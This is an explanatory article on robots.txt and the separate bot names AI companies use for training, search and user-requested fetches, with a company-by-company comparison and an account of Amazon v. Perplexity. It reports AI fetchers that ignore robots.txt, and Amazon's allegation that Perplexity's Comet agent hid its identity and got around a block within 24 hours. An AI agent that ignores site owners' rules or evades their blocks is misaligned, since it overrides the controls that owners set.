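# Separate AI crawlers for training, search and user requests: how much control they give website owners

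## How robots.txt works and why AI bots were given separate names

Web crawlers are programs that automatically request pages from websites. Companies that build AI systems use crawlers and similar bots for three jobs: collecting text to train models, building an index that a search engine or AI assistant later uses to answer queries, and fetching a page during a conversation to help answer a user's question. Several of these companies use a separately named bot for each job. This lets a website owner accept one use of a page and refuse another, usually with a few lines in robots.txt, a public text file at the root of the site.

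Robots.txt dates from 1994 and doesn't block bots by itself. It lists bot names and page paths but has no standard way to describe a purpose, so a website owner can refuse a particular use, such as AI training, only if that use has its own bot name.

### What happens when a bot visits

Before fetching /news/today.html from a newspaper's site, a compliant crawler requests /robots.txt from the same server. It finds the rules for its own name in the file and fetches the page only if they permit that path. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9309, advises crawlers not to rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so an owner's change may take a day to reach even a compliant crawler. If the server replies that the file is "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site, so the protocol gives all crawlers full access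 to a site whose owner has never created the file. If the server returns an error instead, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits, though it may treat the file as absent if the error lasts for a long time (the standard gives 30 days as an example).

Each request also carries a line of text, the user agent, in which the program identifies itself. When OpenAI first documented its crawler GPTBot in August 2023, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT New Web Crawler* (2023) reproduced the full string. It starts with "Mozilla/5.0", as a browser's does, and has "GPTBot/1.0" near the end, with a link to a page about the bot. Website owners use the short name, GPTBot, to refer to the crawler in robots.txt. The sender writes the user agent and can put anything in it, including the name of another company's bot.

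Nothing in the exchange makes the server enforce robots.txt. A program that skips the file and requests a page directly will normally get it, just as a browser would. Koster and colleagues write, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." They advise owners who need protection to use passwords or another real security measure, and warn that anyone can read the paths listed in robots.txt.

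### From a mailing list to a standard

Robots.txt began as a remedy for overloaded servers. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) lists the complaints of the time. Some robots overwhelmed servers with rapid requests or retrieved the same files repeatedly. Others wandered into very deep trees of generated pages or triggered scripts that performed actions such as casting votes. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, ran one of the affected sites. In *Important*, a message to a web mailing list on 25 February, Koster (1994) proposed a file that needed no change to servers, browsers or protocols and could offer "a partial solution". By 30 June most robot authors on a dedicated list had agreed on a text, with the caveat that it was "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already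 followed it or had authors who promised they soon would. It must have helped that robot authors were discussing the rules directly with others who had a stake in them.

For 25 years robots.txt had no official standard, and developers interpreted it somewhat differently, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Google and Koster then took a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The resulting standard, RFC 9309, was published in September 2022. Three of its four authors worked at Google, as Rijo points out in *Explaining robots.txt* (2026). The standard added error handling, caching and size limits but did not change the substance of the 1994 rules.

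### Which rules apply to which bot

A robots.txt file consists of groups of lines. Each group starts with one or more user-agent lines, each naming a bot, followed by allow and disallow lines, each giving a path. To check whether it may fetch a page, a crawler finds the group that applies to it and compares the page's path with that group's rules.

A crawler looks for the group headed by its name, ignoring capitalization. If two groups have its name, it merges them. If none does, it follows the wildcard group, which is headed by an asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. A bot with its own group therefore ignores the wildcard group completely. Google's documentation for site owners says that named and wildcard groups "are not combined". This rule goes back to the 1994 text, where it made exceptions possible. One example there closes an endless set of generated pages to all robots,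 then readmits one, "cybermapper", by giving it its own group with an empty disallow line. Cybermapper would have remained blocked if the wildcard rules still applied to it.

A rule applies to every path that starts with the path it lists. "Disallow: /help" covers both /help.html and /help/index.html, while "Disallow: /help/" covers only the second. If several rules match, the longest applies, regardless of order in the group, and an allow rule takes precedence over a disallow rule of equal length. If no rule matches, the page is open. *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, an analysis of about 12 million sites' files from July 2025, quotes a file from the video site Vimeo that relies on the longest-match rule. One short rule closes the whole site to GPTBot, and longer ones reopen the blog and five other sections.

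Take a newspaper that keeps a subscriber area under /members/ and wants no bots there. It does not want its articles used for training. It would like search engines to list its news and a folder of free back issues, but not the rest of its archive. An AI company visits with three bots, here given the invented names TrainBot, IndexBot and FetchBot, and the owner has written this file:

```
User-agent: *
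Disallow: /members/

User-agent: TrainBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: IndexBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

| Page | TrainBot | IndexBot | FetchBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| /news/today.html | no | yes | yes |
| /archive/1998.html | no | no | yes |
| /archive/free/guide.html | no | yes | yes |
| /members/list.html | no | **yes** | no |

IndexBot may read the free back issues because "/archive/free/", at 14 characters, is a longer match than "/archive/", at 9. It may also read the members' pages, because the first two lines, which the owner thought applied to every bot, apply only to bots without a group of their own. Repeating "Disallow: /members/" under IndexBot would close those pages to it. FetchBot has no group, so it follows the wildcard rules and may read the entire archive. The refusal addressed to TrainBot does not apply to FetchBot, although both bots belong to the same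 company.

People do make the IndexBot mistake. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Why It May Ignore Robots.txt And Negatively Impact SEO* describes an online shop whose spam-filled search-result pages appeared in Google although its robots.txt disallowed them. John Mueller of Google found a file that seemed to be the shop's, though he was not certain. It had a separate group for Googlebot, Google's main search crawler, so Googlebot ignored the rules in the wildcard group. Mueller advised either copying those rules into the Googlebot group or writing them once beneath a list of all the bots that should follow them.

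Many site owners could make this error. In the July 2025 data, 97.4% of robots.txt files had at least one wildcard rule. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found in 2026 that 30.7% of 11,100 leading sites named at least one specific bot (*75% of the web uses robots.txt*). Neither figure measures how many owners got the combination wrong. Owners risk the error each time they add a new bot name to a file with wildcard rules, which is a small drawback of having separate names.

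### Three jobs and the trouble with one name

A training crawler copies pages that may go into a model, and once they do, there is no practical way to remove them. Fox (2026) notes in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that a block affects only future training. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) gives the technical reason, recorded at a 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies convened by the Internet Architecture Board. Every answer draws on the whole model, so nobody can isolate one publisher's contribution and withhold it. Several participants said that training sends no readers back to the site, and some regarded AI as hostile to publishers because it can take readers away. Fox nevertheless recommends that most sites let models train on their content, while granting that needs vary.

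Search crawlers also copy pages, but into an index that the operator keeps refreshing, so a page that its owner closes to crawlers will eventually drop out. Most owners have wanted search crawlers to come because the site gets links and visitors in return. That return becomes less certain when an assistant uses the index to write its own answer, a practice known as grounding, because the reader may not need to click.

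A user fetcher requests a page when someone's question or instruction calls for it. Google distinguishes crawlers, which follow links from page to page, from fetchers, which "request a single URL when prompted by a user". The site provides one page each time, and in return it may get a citation, a visit or, if the assistant is shopping for the user, a sale. It may get nothing if the user only wanted the answer.

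It is unclear whether the protocol applies to this last kind of bot. Koster and colleagues' RFC defines crawlers as "automated clients" and gives search engines that follow links as an example. *The Web Robots FAQ*, which Koster maintained on the Web Robots Pages in the 1990s, defined a robot more narrowly, as a program that retrieves a document and then, recursively, the documents it links to. It excluded browsers because a human operates them. A program that fetches one page at a person's request fits the RFC's definition fairly well but fits the older one badly.

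If TrainBot, IndexBot and FetchBot all went by the name CompanyBot, the newspaper would have to give all three the same rules. It could keep its articles out of training only by also removing them from the company's search results and its users' conversations. Owners face a similar problem with Common Crawl, an organisation whose collections of web pages many others reuse. EFF, the digital rights group, pointed out in December 2023 that an owner who blocks Common Crawl's crawler withdraws from all its data sets, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Participants at the 2024 workshop expected the same "collateral damage" wherever one crawl serves both AI and another purpose, and some feared that owners would close off much of the web.

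Operators also have a reason to split the jobs, since a company whose search crawler has a separate name may keep its access to sites that refuse training. RFC 9309 doesn't require them to do this and only recommends that the user agent describe the crawler's purpose. Site owners began using the first AI names quickly. According to *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, GPTBot appeared in no robots.txt files before August 2023, in almost 125,000 sites' files by the end of that month's count, and in 578,000 by November. In September 2023, Google added Google-Extended, a control token, which is a name that no bot sends and that governs how Google may use pages it has already crawled.

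### What control can mean

Separate bot names may let a website owner state a choice without ensuring that crawlers obey it or that the owner can bear its consequences. These are three different kinds of control, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

To state a choice in robots.txt, website owners need a name for what they are refusing and access to the file. In *Google's Illyes*, Southern (2026) reports that Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote RFC 9309, explained that the standard covers crawling but not what happens to the content afterwards. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a draft for the IETF, proposes a separate kind of line for usage, so that an owner could leave a page open to crawlers but mark it as closed to training. Until a system like this is in general use, owners have to follow each company's announcements and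 add new names as they appear. People who publish on a large platform such as YouTube can't add names themselves, because the platform's administrators control the file.

Bot operators decide whether to obey robots.txt. Fox finds that it works for training and search crawlers but that most user fetchers ignore it. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports data showing that ChatGPT's page-fetching bot reaches sites that disallow it. Owners can look for such visits in their server logs, but the logs don't show what a company does with a page after copying it. Participants at the 2024 workshop mentioned the lack of any way to monitor compliance more often than any other cause of distrust.

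Sites that block a crawler can lose readers. According to Fox, some news publishers who wanted to keep Google News away from their articles expected readers to come to their sites directly, but readers did not. Some site owners at the time decided that opting out was not worth the audience they would lose. A block can also exclude more services than the owner intends. Fox notes that a site that blocks Googlebot also blocks the search engine Brave, which Anthropic's assistant Claude uses to search the web.

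## OpenAI's three bots and how other companies divide theirs

OpenAI has a separate bot for each of the three jobs. GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when one is needed to answer a user's question. OpenAI describes each robots.txt setting as "independent of the others". It gives the example of a site that allows OAI-SearchBot so that its pages can appear in ChatGPT's search results, but disallows GPTBot to keep them out of training.

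A disallow rule in robots.txt has a different effect on each bot. For GPTBot, it "indicates a site's content should not be used in training" OpenAI's foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its products. For OAI-SearchBot, it removes the site from ChatGPT's search answers, though ChatGPT may still show a bare link to it. For ChatGPT-User, it may have no effect, because OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to visits that a user starts. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed file. It gives no figure for training, where a site owner would have trouble noticing a delay.

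OpenAI added a fourth bot in April 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OAI-AdsBot* (2026). OAI-AdsBot visits only pages that advertisers submit as ads on ChatGPT, to check that they comply with OpenAI's policies, so other site owners can ignore it. OpenAI may also use the pages' text to decide when to show the ad, but says it doesn't train foundation models on what the bot collects. It recommends that advertisers allow both OAI-AdsBot and OAI-SearchBot.

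### One article by three routes

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article at /news/today.html and has this robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot finds the group for it in robots.txt and does not crawl the article. OpenAI's promise covers the site's content, not just GPTBot's visits. For example, someone who has agreed to let OpenAI train on their browsing might open the article in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. According to OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers*, the company would still leave the article out of training because the site disallows GPTBot.

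OAI-SearchBot may fetch the article, and ChatGPT can then summarize it in a search answer and link to it. OpenAI recommends allowing the bot "to help ensure" that a site appears, but doesn't guarantee a place in any answer. The newspaper can count the readers who arrive this way, because ChatGPT adds a label to its search links that ordinary analytics software can detect.

The file has no rules for ChatGPT-User and no wildcard group, so it doesn't restrict that bot. If someone asks ChatGPT about the article, ChatGPT-User may immediately request it from the newspaper's server. OpenAI says that this bot doesn't crawl the web automatically and isn't used to decide whether a page may appear in search. In an earlier version of the documentation, which Search Engine World's *OpenAI* reproduces, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT might include a link to the source in its response, but it no longer mentions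 a link.

Could OpenAI train on the copies that OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User fetch? The earlier version addressed this for each bot. OpenAI wrote that OAI-SearchBot was "not used to crawl content to train" its foundation models, and it had a similar line for ChatGPT-User. Neither statement is in the current documentation. OpenAI reworded the OAI-SearchBot entry in December 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025). (Its summary gets the deleted sentence backwards, as though the bot had been collecting training data until then.)

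The deletions probably make little difference to the newspaper. Its GPTBot rule opts the site's content in general out of training, and the most natural reading is that this includes pages OpenAI fetches under its other bot names. But the newspaper now has to infer this, because OpenAI no longer says it explicitly.

### One crawl for both purposes

In the same revision, OpenAI added that it "may use the results from just one crawl for both use cases" if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. If the newspaper deleted its GPTBot rule, OAI-SearchBot could request the article once, and OpenAI could put that copy in both its search index and its training data. The server log would then show one visit from OAI-SearchBot and possibly none from GPTBot.

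OpenAI shares crawls between the two uses to avoid crawling the same pages twice. This means noticeably fewer requests for a site with many pages, and it respects the choice of an owner who has allowed both uses. But it also makes it harder to tell from a site's log how often OpenAI collects training data. Momentic's *AI user agents, bots and crawlers to watch (October 2026 update)* (2025) includes figures from the site of Momentic, a marketing agency that sells AI search measurement and whose robots.txt allows all bots. Between August 31 and October 18, 2026, the network that delivers the site's pages verified 2,401 requests from OAI-SearchBot and only 176 from GPTBot. The 176 may understate how often OpenAI collected training data, because any of the 2,401 OAI-SearchBot requests may have supplied it too. These figures come from one marketing site, and the ratio may be quite different elsewhere.

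The newspaper in the example allows only OAI-SearchBot, so the provision doesn't apply to it. But OpenAI still has a copy of the article, and evidently has a way to use a page from one crawl for two purposes. The newspaper therefore relies on OpenAI to record its refusal and keep its promise not to train on the copy.

The newspaper can't verify that promise from its server logs. At most, it might be able to confirm that GPTBot read robots.txt and then stayed away, since OpenAI publishes each bot's IP addresses and may mark its requests for the file. None of this suggests that OpenAI breaks the promise, but an outsider would be unlikely to find out if it did.

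For a site like this, GPTBot's name works much like a control token, because the owner writes it in robots.txt partly to govern pages that a different bot has already fetched. OpenAI doesn't say whether a site counts as having "allowed both bots" if its owner blocks GPTBot at the server but never mentions it in robots.txt. It is safer to disallow GPTBot in robots.txt as well.

### What a refusal leaves in place

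Blocking GPTBot, or any other training crawler, affects only later training. Anthropic likewise says that restricting its training crawler signals that a site's "future materials" should stay out of its training datasets. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the robots.txt lines that stop its crawler from visiting a site, but those lines alone don't affect pages it has already collected.

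The rule also doesn't apply to copies on other people's sites. If a blog reposts the newspaper's article and allows GPTBot, OpenAI may collect the article there. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called robots.txt effective for some content owners but "an incomplete solution", because many creators don't control the sites that carry their work and other people often quote or repost it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches web crawling GPTBot* noted at the bot's launch that so many others scrape the web that blocking GPTBot alone might not keep a site out of training data. An owner who wants to keep a site out of Common Crawl's collections, for example, needs a separate rule for its bot, CCBot.

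Blocking OpenAI's search crawler may not remove a page from search results completely, either. OpenAI may learn a disallowed page's address from another search provider or from a link on a page it has crawled. If the page seems relevant to a user's query, Atlas may then show its link and title. To prevent this, OpenAI recommends the noindex tag, a line in the page's code that asks search engines not to list it. But OAI-SearchBot can read the tag only if robots.txt lets it fetch the page, so an owner who wants a page to disappear entirely must allow the search crawler to access it. Perplexity, the AI search company, may keep more information about blocked pages. In an older help article, it says it may still index a page's domain and headline, along with "a brief factual summary".

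### How other companies divide the jobs

The names below come from the operators' own documentation, except Perplexity's, which Momentic took from Perplexity's crawler page in October 2026.

| Company | Training | Search | User requests | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | One crawl may serve training and search if a site allows both |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | None stated |
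| Mistral | MistralAI-Training | MistralAI-Index | MistralAI-User | None stated |
| Amazon | Amazonbot | Amzn-SearchBot | Amzn-User | Amazonbot also supports other products and services |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Meta-ExternalAgent also indexes content for products |
| Perplexity | None | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | No training crawler |
| Apple | Applebot | Applebot | None listed | Applebot-Extended, a control token, refuses training |
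| Common Crawl | CCBot | None | None | Others reuse its public archive for many purposes |

Of these companies, Mistral, a French AI developer, separates the jobs most sharply. Mistral says that content from MistralAI-Index is not used for "generative AI training of any kind" and that MistralAI-Training is not used for search indexing or answering live questions. Together, these statements rule out a shared crawl like OpenAI's. Amazon says that Amzn-SearchBot "does not crawl content for generative AI model training". Read literally, that is a slightly weaker promise because it covers only the purpose of the crawl, not every later use of the copy, though the wording may just be loose.

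Anthropic documents the same division as OpenAI, but without a shared-crawl provision. It says only that blocking Claude-SearchBot "may" reduce a site's visibility in users' search results. That caution makes sense if Claude searches the web through Brave, as Fox reports, since Brave could still return the site's pages.

Owners who block Amazonbot or Meta-ExternalAgent to refuse training may also block other uses of their pages. Amazonbot collects pages to improve Amazon's products and services in general, and Amazon may also train models on them. Meta gives two example uses for Meta-ExternalAgent, training foundation models and "improving products by indexing content directly", but doesn't say which products. A site that blocks Meta-ExternalAgent can still allow Meta-WebIndexer, which serves search in the Meta AI assistant. Instead of blocking Amazonbot, an owner can put a noarchive tag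 on a page, which Amazon treats as a request not to train on that page. Meta has no equivalent and says it prefers robots.txt to "non-standard formats like NoAI tags".

Meta's user fetcher now has a second purpose too. In 2024, Meta described Meta-ExternalFetcher as fetching individual links for users "to support specific product functions". The current description adds "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", where agentic AI means software that navigates websites to complete tasks. A visit requested by a user may therefore also help Meta develop its AI.

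Apple uses a single crawler, Applebot, to collect pages for search in Siri, Safari and Spotlight (the search tool on Apple devices), and it may train its foundation models on the same pages. Owners can refuse training by disallowing Applebot-Extended. They can also add a nosnippet tag to a page to keep it out of AI-written answers while leaving it in search. Owners can therefore control these uses separately without separate bots, but Apple has to apply their choices after it crawls the pages.

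If a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows Googlebot's rules. A site that allows Googlebot by name may therefore also allow Applebot, and Apple may train on the site's pages unless the owner also refuses Applebot-Extended. Similarly, if a file allows other search bots but doesn't mention Amazon's Amzn-SearchBot, Amzn-SearchBot follows the rules for those bots.

Perplexity has no training crawler because, according to its older help article, it doesn't build foundation models. Common Crawl documents only CCBot. Momentic found no crawler documentation from xAI, Cohere or ByteDance, although bot names associated with all three appear in server logs. Owners can write rules for those names, but they have no published promise that the bots will follow them.

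Companies also differ in how long they take to apply a change to robots.txt. Meta asks owners to allow up to 24 hours. Amazon also says about 24 hours, but adds that its crawlers may use a copy of the file up to 30 days old, and doesn't explain how the two figures fit together. DuckDuckGo, whose search engine also writes AI-assisted answers, takes 72 hours, according to Momentic.

### The case for the split and the number of names

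The companies present separate bots as a way for owners to refuse training and still appear in search results. When OpenAI announced a prototype of its search feature in July 2024, it stressed that search was "separate from training". OpenAI's *SearchGPT Prototype* (2024) says sites can appear in results "even if they opt out of generative AI training". Anthropic says it uses different robots for "transparency and choice".

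The argument for separate settings is a good one, especially because allowing search is much easier to reverse than allowing training. A newspaper that allows OAI-SearchBot can later leave ChatGPT's search answers in about a day, apart from the odd link, but it can't undo training. Separate settings let an undecided owner try search and count the readers it sends before deciding whether to allow training. With a single setting, the owner would have to allow both.

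Separate crawlers give website owners a growing list of names to keep track of. OpenAI documented GPTBot in August 2023 and OAI-SearchBot the following summer, and now lists four bots. Meta, which was still rolling out Meta-ExternalAgent in October 2024, lists five crawlers, including one for link previews and one for advertising. Momentic's sample file for refusing training while allowing search and user requests needs 19 names. Momentic left out Amazonbot and Applebot because it regards each as serving both training and search. Some names also go out of use. Anthropic's documentation no longer mentions anthropic-ai or Claude-Web, which Momentic's earlier lists included.

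In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, published in October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged the burden on website owners, who had needed to identify individual crawlers and "maintain separate rules for each and every provider". It agreed to honor a shared signal against training but will also keep its existing crawler controls.

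## Whether a page fetched for a user has been crawled

Even a website owner who keeps up with every new bot name may be unable to block user fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, in robots.txt. Anthropic says its user fetcher follows the file. Perplexity and Google say theirs generally ignore it, and OpenAI says the rules may not apply. All three companies that claim an exemption say it is because a person asked for the page.

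### What each company says

Anthropic makes the firmest promise, saying that disabling Claude-User "prevents our system from retrieving your content in response to a user query", although the site may then be harder to find when people ask Claude to search the web. This seems to apply even to links that users paste into a chat. When Anthropic introduced that feature in May 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, tested it and found that Claude-User appeared to obey robots.txt.

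Claude can also carry out tasks in browsers that Anthropic hosts, under the name Claude-Agent. Anthropic covers these browsers on a separate page, and its promise about robots.txt applies to the three bots on its crawler page. Known Agents' *What is Claude-Web* also treats Claude-Agent as separate, describing it as an agent that navigates websites and completes multi-step tasks. A rule for Claude-User therefore may not stop Claude-Agent.

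Perplexity takes the opposite position. *Perplexity-User*, a page by Can AI See It, a company that sells bot monitoring, quotes Perplexity's documentation: "Because a user requested the fetch, this fetcher generally ignores robots.txt rules." In its commentary on the page, the company says Perplexity claims to respect the file, which is hard to reconcile with the quotation. Southern, who compared the companies' policies in August 2026, also reports that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt.

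Google has a class of these bots, which it calls user-triggered fetchers, and explains their exemption in almost the same words as Perplexity. Google-Read-Aloud fetches a page to read it to someone, Google-NotebookLM fetches the sources that people add to their research projects, and Feedfetcher collects news feeds. In March 2026, according to the advertising news site PPC Land, Google added Google-Agent, the name for AI agents on its servers that "navigate the web and perform actions upon user request". Google describes fetchers in general as programs that usually make a single request for a user. That description fits Google-NotebookLM well, but an agent that navigates a website may request many pages.

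Google's fetchers at least send their names. Search Engine Journal points out that an owner can set a server to refuse Google-NotebookLM by name. PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* explains that Google also publishes a separate list of IP addresses for Google-Agent. An owner can use this list to check whether a visitor using that name is genuine.

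OpenAI has the vaguest policy. It says robots.txt rules "may not apply" but doesn't say when they do, so an owner who disallows ChatGPT-User can't tell from the documentation whether the line will have any effect.

### How OpenAI changed its wording

OpenAI used to give owners more reason to expect ChatGPT-User to obey robots.txt. In an earlier version of its crawler page, which Search Engine World reproduces, OpenAI said that it "uses the following robots.txt tags" to let owners manage how their sites work with AI, and it listed ChatGPT-User as one of the three. It didn't explicitly promise that the bot would obey, but most owners would have read it that way.

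On December 9, 2025, OpenAI narrowed that sentence to the tags for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, and added that robots.txt rules may not apply to actions a user initiates. It also extended its description of ChatGPT-User to cover custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose, and GPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside applications. Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, spotted the changes, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. PPC Land concluded that ChatGPT-User "will ignore" robots.txt, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. It is unclear from the new wording whether the bot's behavior changed in December or whether it had already been ignoring some rules.

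According to PPC Land, the advertising trade body IAB Australia concluded in July 2026 that robots.txt isn't a reliable control for live agents.

### The case for treating it as browsing

Someone who opens a page in Firefox doesn't check robots.txt first, and website owners don't expect them to. Companies that exempt their fetchers from robots.txt say that an assistant opening a page for its user is doing the same thing and should have the same freedom.

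Perplexity made this case in August 2025, after the network company Cloudflare accused it of disguising its crawlers. *Debating The Open Internet* (Harrison, 2025) sets out the exchange. Perplexity distinguished automated crawling, which collects pages in bulk before anyone asks for them, from its own agents, which "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" and use it immediately. It warned that a company able to block such agents could also block email programs and browsers. The result, it said, would be "a two-tiered internet" where people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies have approved their tools. Perplexity's business depends on winning this argument, but ordinary users make it too. Harrison quotes one who asked why a language model visiting a site on their behalf should have a different legal status from their Firefox browser.

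The worry about approved tools is partly justified. Google-Read-Aloud is in the same class as Google's AI agents, and a rule that let owners refuse all software acting for a reader would also let them refuse Google-Read-Aloud. The history of robots.txt also supports the companies' position. Koster proposed the file to remedy overloaded servers, and fetching one page for one person doesn't overload a server.

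The standard itself, RFC 9309, gives only limited support to the argument that a fetch doesn't count as crawling if a person sets it off. Its definition refers to "automated clients" without mentioning who started the program. That leaves some room for the argument, but the phrase could just as easily cover a program that picks an address and requests the page without anyone clicking on anything.

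### What website owners reply

The user of an assistant often decides much less than the user of a browser. The model decides whether to look anything up, which pages to open and how many. A single question can lead to dozens of requests to sites the user has never heard of. This reply bears most directly on whether the fetch is crawling, because choosing which pages to visit is a large part of what a crawler does.

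Owners also complain that they get nothing in return. Harrison quotes one who says that agents "won't see nor click any ads" and won't sign up for a newsletter or buy the owner a coffee. Another says that each answer makes the user less likely to visit. Harrison thinks that people have always given their attention in exchange for free pages, and that something must replace it if agents take over the reading. (Harrison is a partner at the investment firm Contrary, which discloses that its clients may hold positions in the companies it writes about.) Cloudflare similarly reasons that an ad on a page is a sign that the owner wanted a person to see it.

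This is a good reason for wanting a say over user fetchers, but it doesn't make them crawlers. A person with an ad blocker doesn't see the ads either, and robots.txt has never kept that person out. Some AI companies and their supporters say that the visitors they do send are more likely to buy something, though Harrison gives no figures.

The volume of these fetches is harder to judge. PPC Land reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT was handling more than a billion searches a week. If each search led to one page fetch, that would be over 1,600 requests a second across the web. The true figure could be higher, since a question may require several pages, or lower, since ChatGPT can answer some questions from its index without visiting a site. The load would probably be modest for most sites, but it grows as assistants become more popular. Asking an assistant to read 50 pages also takes much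 less effort than reading them.

### Three kinds of request

If someone pastes the address of a newspaper article into an assistant and asks for a summary, the comparison with a browser works well. The user has chosen the page, the assistant requests it once, and the user could have opened it in a browser and copied the text across. The newspaper may lose a reader who is satisfied with the summary, but it would also lose that reader if a friend summarized the article. Anthropic nonetheless lets the newspaper refuse the request. A refusal only slightly inconveniences the user, who can still open the page themselves.

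The browser argument is noticeably weaker when the assistant chooses which pages to open. Suppose a user asks which heat pump would suit an old house, and the assistant writes the search queries, opens ten of the results and decides when it has read enough. A person might also open ten tabs, so ten requests aren't excessive in themselves. But that person would see all ten sites, including their ads, and might return to one of them, while the assistant may cite only two or three. If the assistant also follows links from one page to the next, it comes close to the definition of a robot in Koster's FAQ from the 1990s.

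Owners have some indirect control over this second kind of request. An assistant usually finds the ten pages through a search index, and OpenAI tells owners to use OAI-SearchBot for "managing Search opt outs and automatic crawl". A site that disallows OAI-SearchBot will therefore probably get fewer visits from ChatGPT-User too. But OpenAI doesn't promise this, and the site would no longer appear in ChatGPT's search answers. ChatGPT-User could also still fetch a page when a user pastes its link.

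Finally, suppose the user tells the assistant to check five news sites at seven every morning and send a digest. That one instruction leads to 1,825 visits a year, and the user may be asleep during most of them. An operator could say that the user initiated each visit, but someone at an AI company also starts every training crawl, so a person starting the process can't be enough to make it browsing rather than crawling. Perplexity's defense, that a real person has just requested something specific and will use it immediately, is also hard to apply here, especially if the user stops reading the digests. OpenAI says that ChatGPT-User doesn't crawl "in an automatic fashion", but a daily check is surely automatic in some sense.

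Feed readers are a precedent for treating even this as a user's request. They have long checked sites for new items without anyone asking each time, and Google classes Feedfetcher as user-triggered, although it describes the bot's job as "crawling RSS or Atom feeds". The precedent is limited because a site that publishes a feed is inviting programs to check it, unlike a site that publishes only ordinary pages.

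An owner might reasonably allow a fetch when a user pastes a link but refuse a scheduled daily check. Robots.txt offers no way to do this with OpenAI, Perplexity or Anthropic, because each lists a single user fetcher and no separate name for scheduled visits.

### Browser agents and Amazon's demand for a name

A browser agent is AI software that clicks and types in a web browser on a user's behalf. Google-Agent identifies itself, but other browser agents send only what the browser would send, so they look like ordinary visitors to the website. The owner has no name to list in robots.txt, and the browser wouldn't read the file anyway.

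*FP-Agent* (2026) tested ways to tell seven such agents apart from people. The technical details of the browser were of limited use, because several agents can share them. The agents' typing, scrolling and mouse movements were much more distinctive. A system that used them detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. This may not keep working, since developers could presumably train agents to move a mouse more like a person.

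The missing name led to *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI assistant. A customer who has logged in to Amazon can tell the assistant to find and buy a product. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user agent, which would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

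PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegations that it then put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon also says that it complained twice in September to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, and that he did not deny Comet was using the store.

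In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" Amazon's efforts to identify the agent. It said Comet gave customers a worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery they were already expecting. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers. Both could be right, because a company's terms may allow it to collect more data than its software actually collects.

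Perplexity also said that easier shopping would mean more sales, and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads". Amazon also has a competing interest, because it offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool that buys from other brands for its customers.

### From the injunction to the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The CFAA is the main US federal law against hacking, and it carries criminal penalties but also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon made a parallel claim under a California law that defines access more broadly.

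At first the dispute was about whether a customer could let Comet into an Amazon account when Amazon had told it to stay out. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's password-protected areas and destroy the data it had obtained there. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she gave Perplexity seven days to seek relief from the court of appeals. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, then suspended the order while it considered the appeal, according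 to Retail Insight Network.

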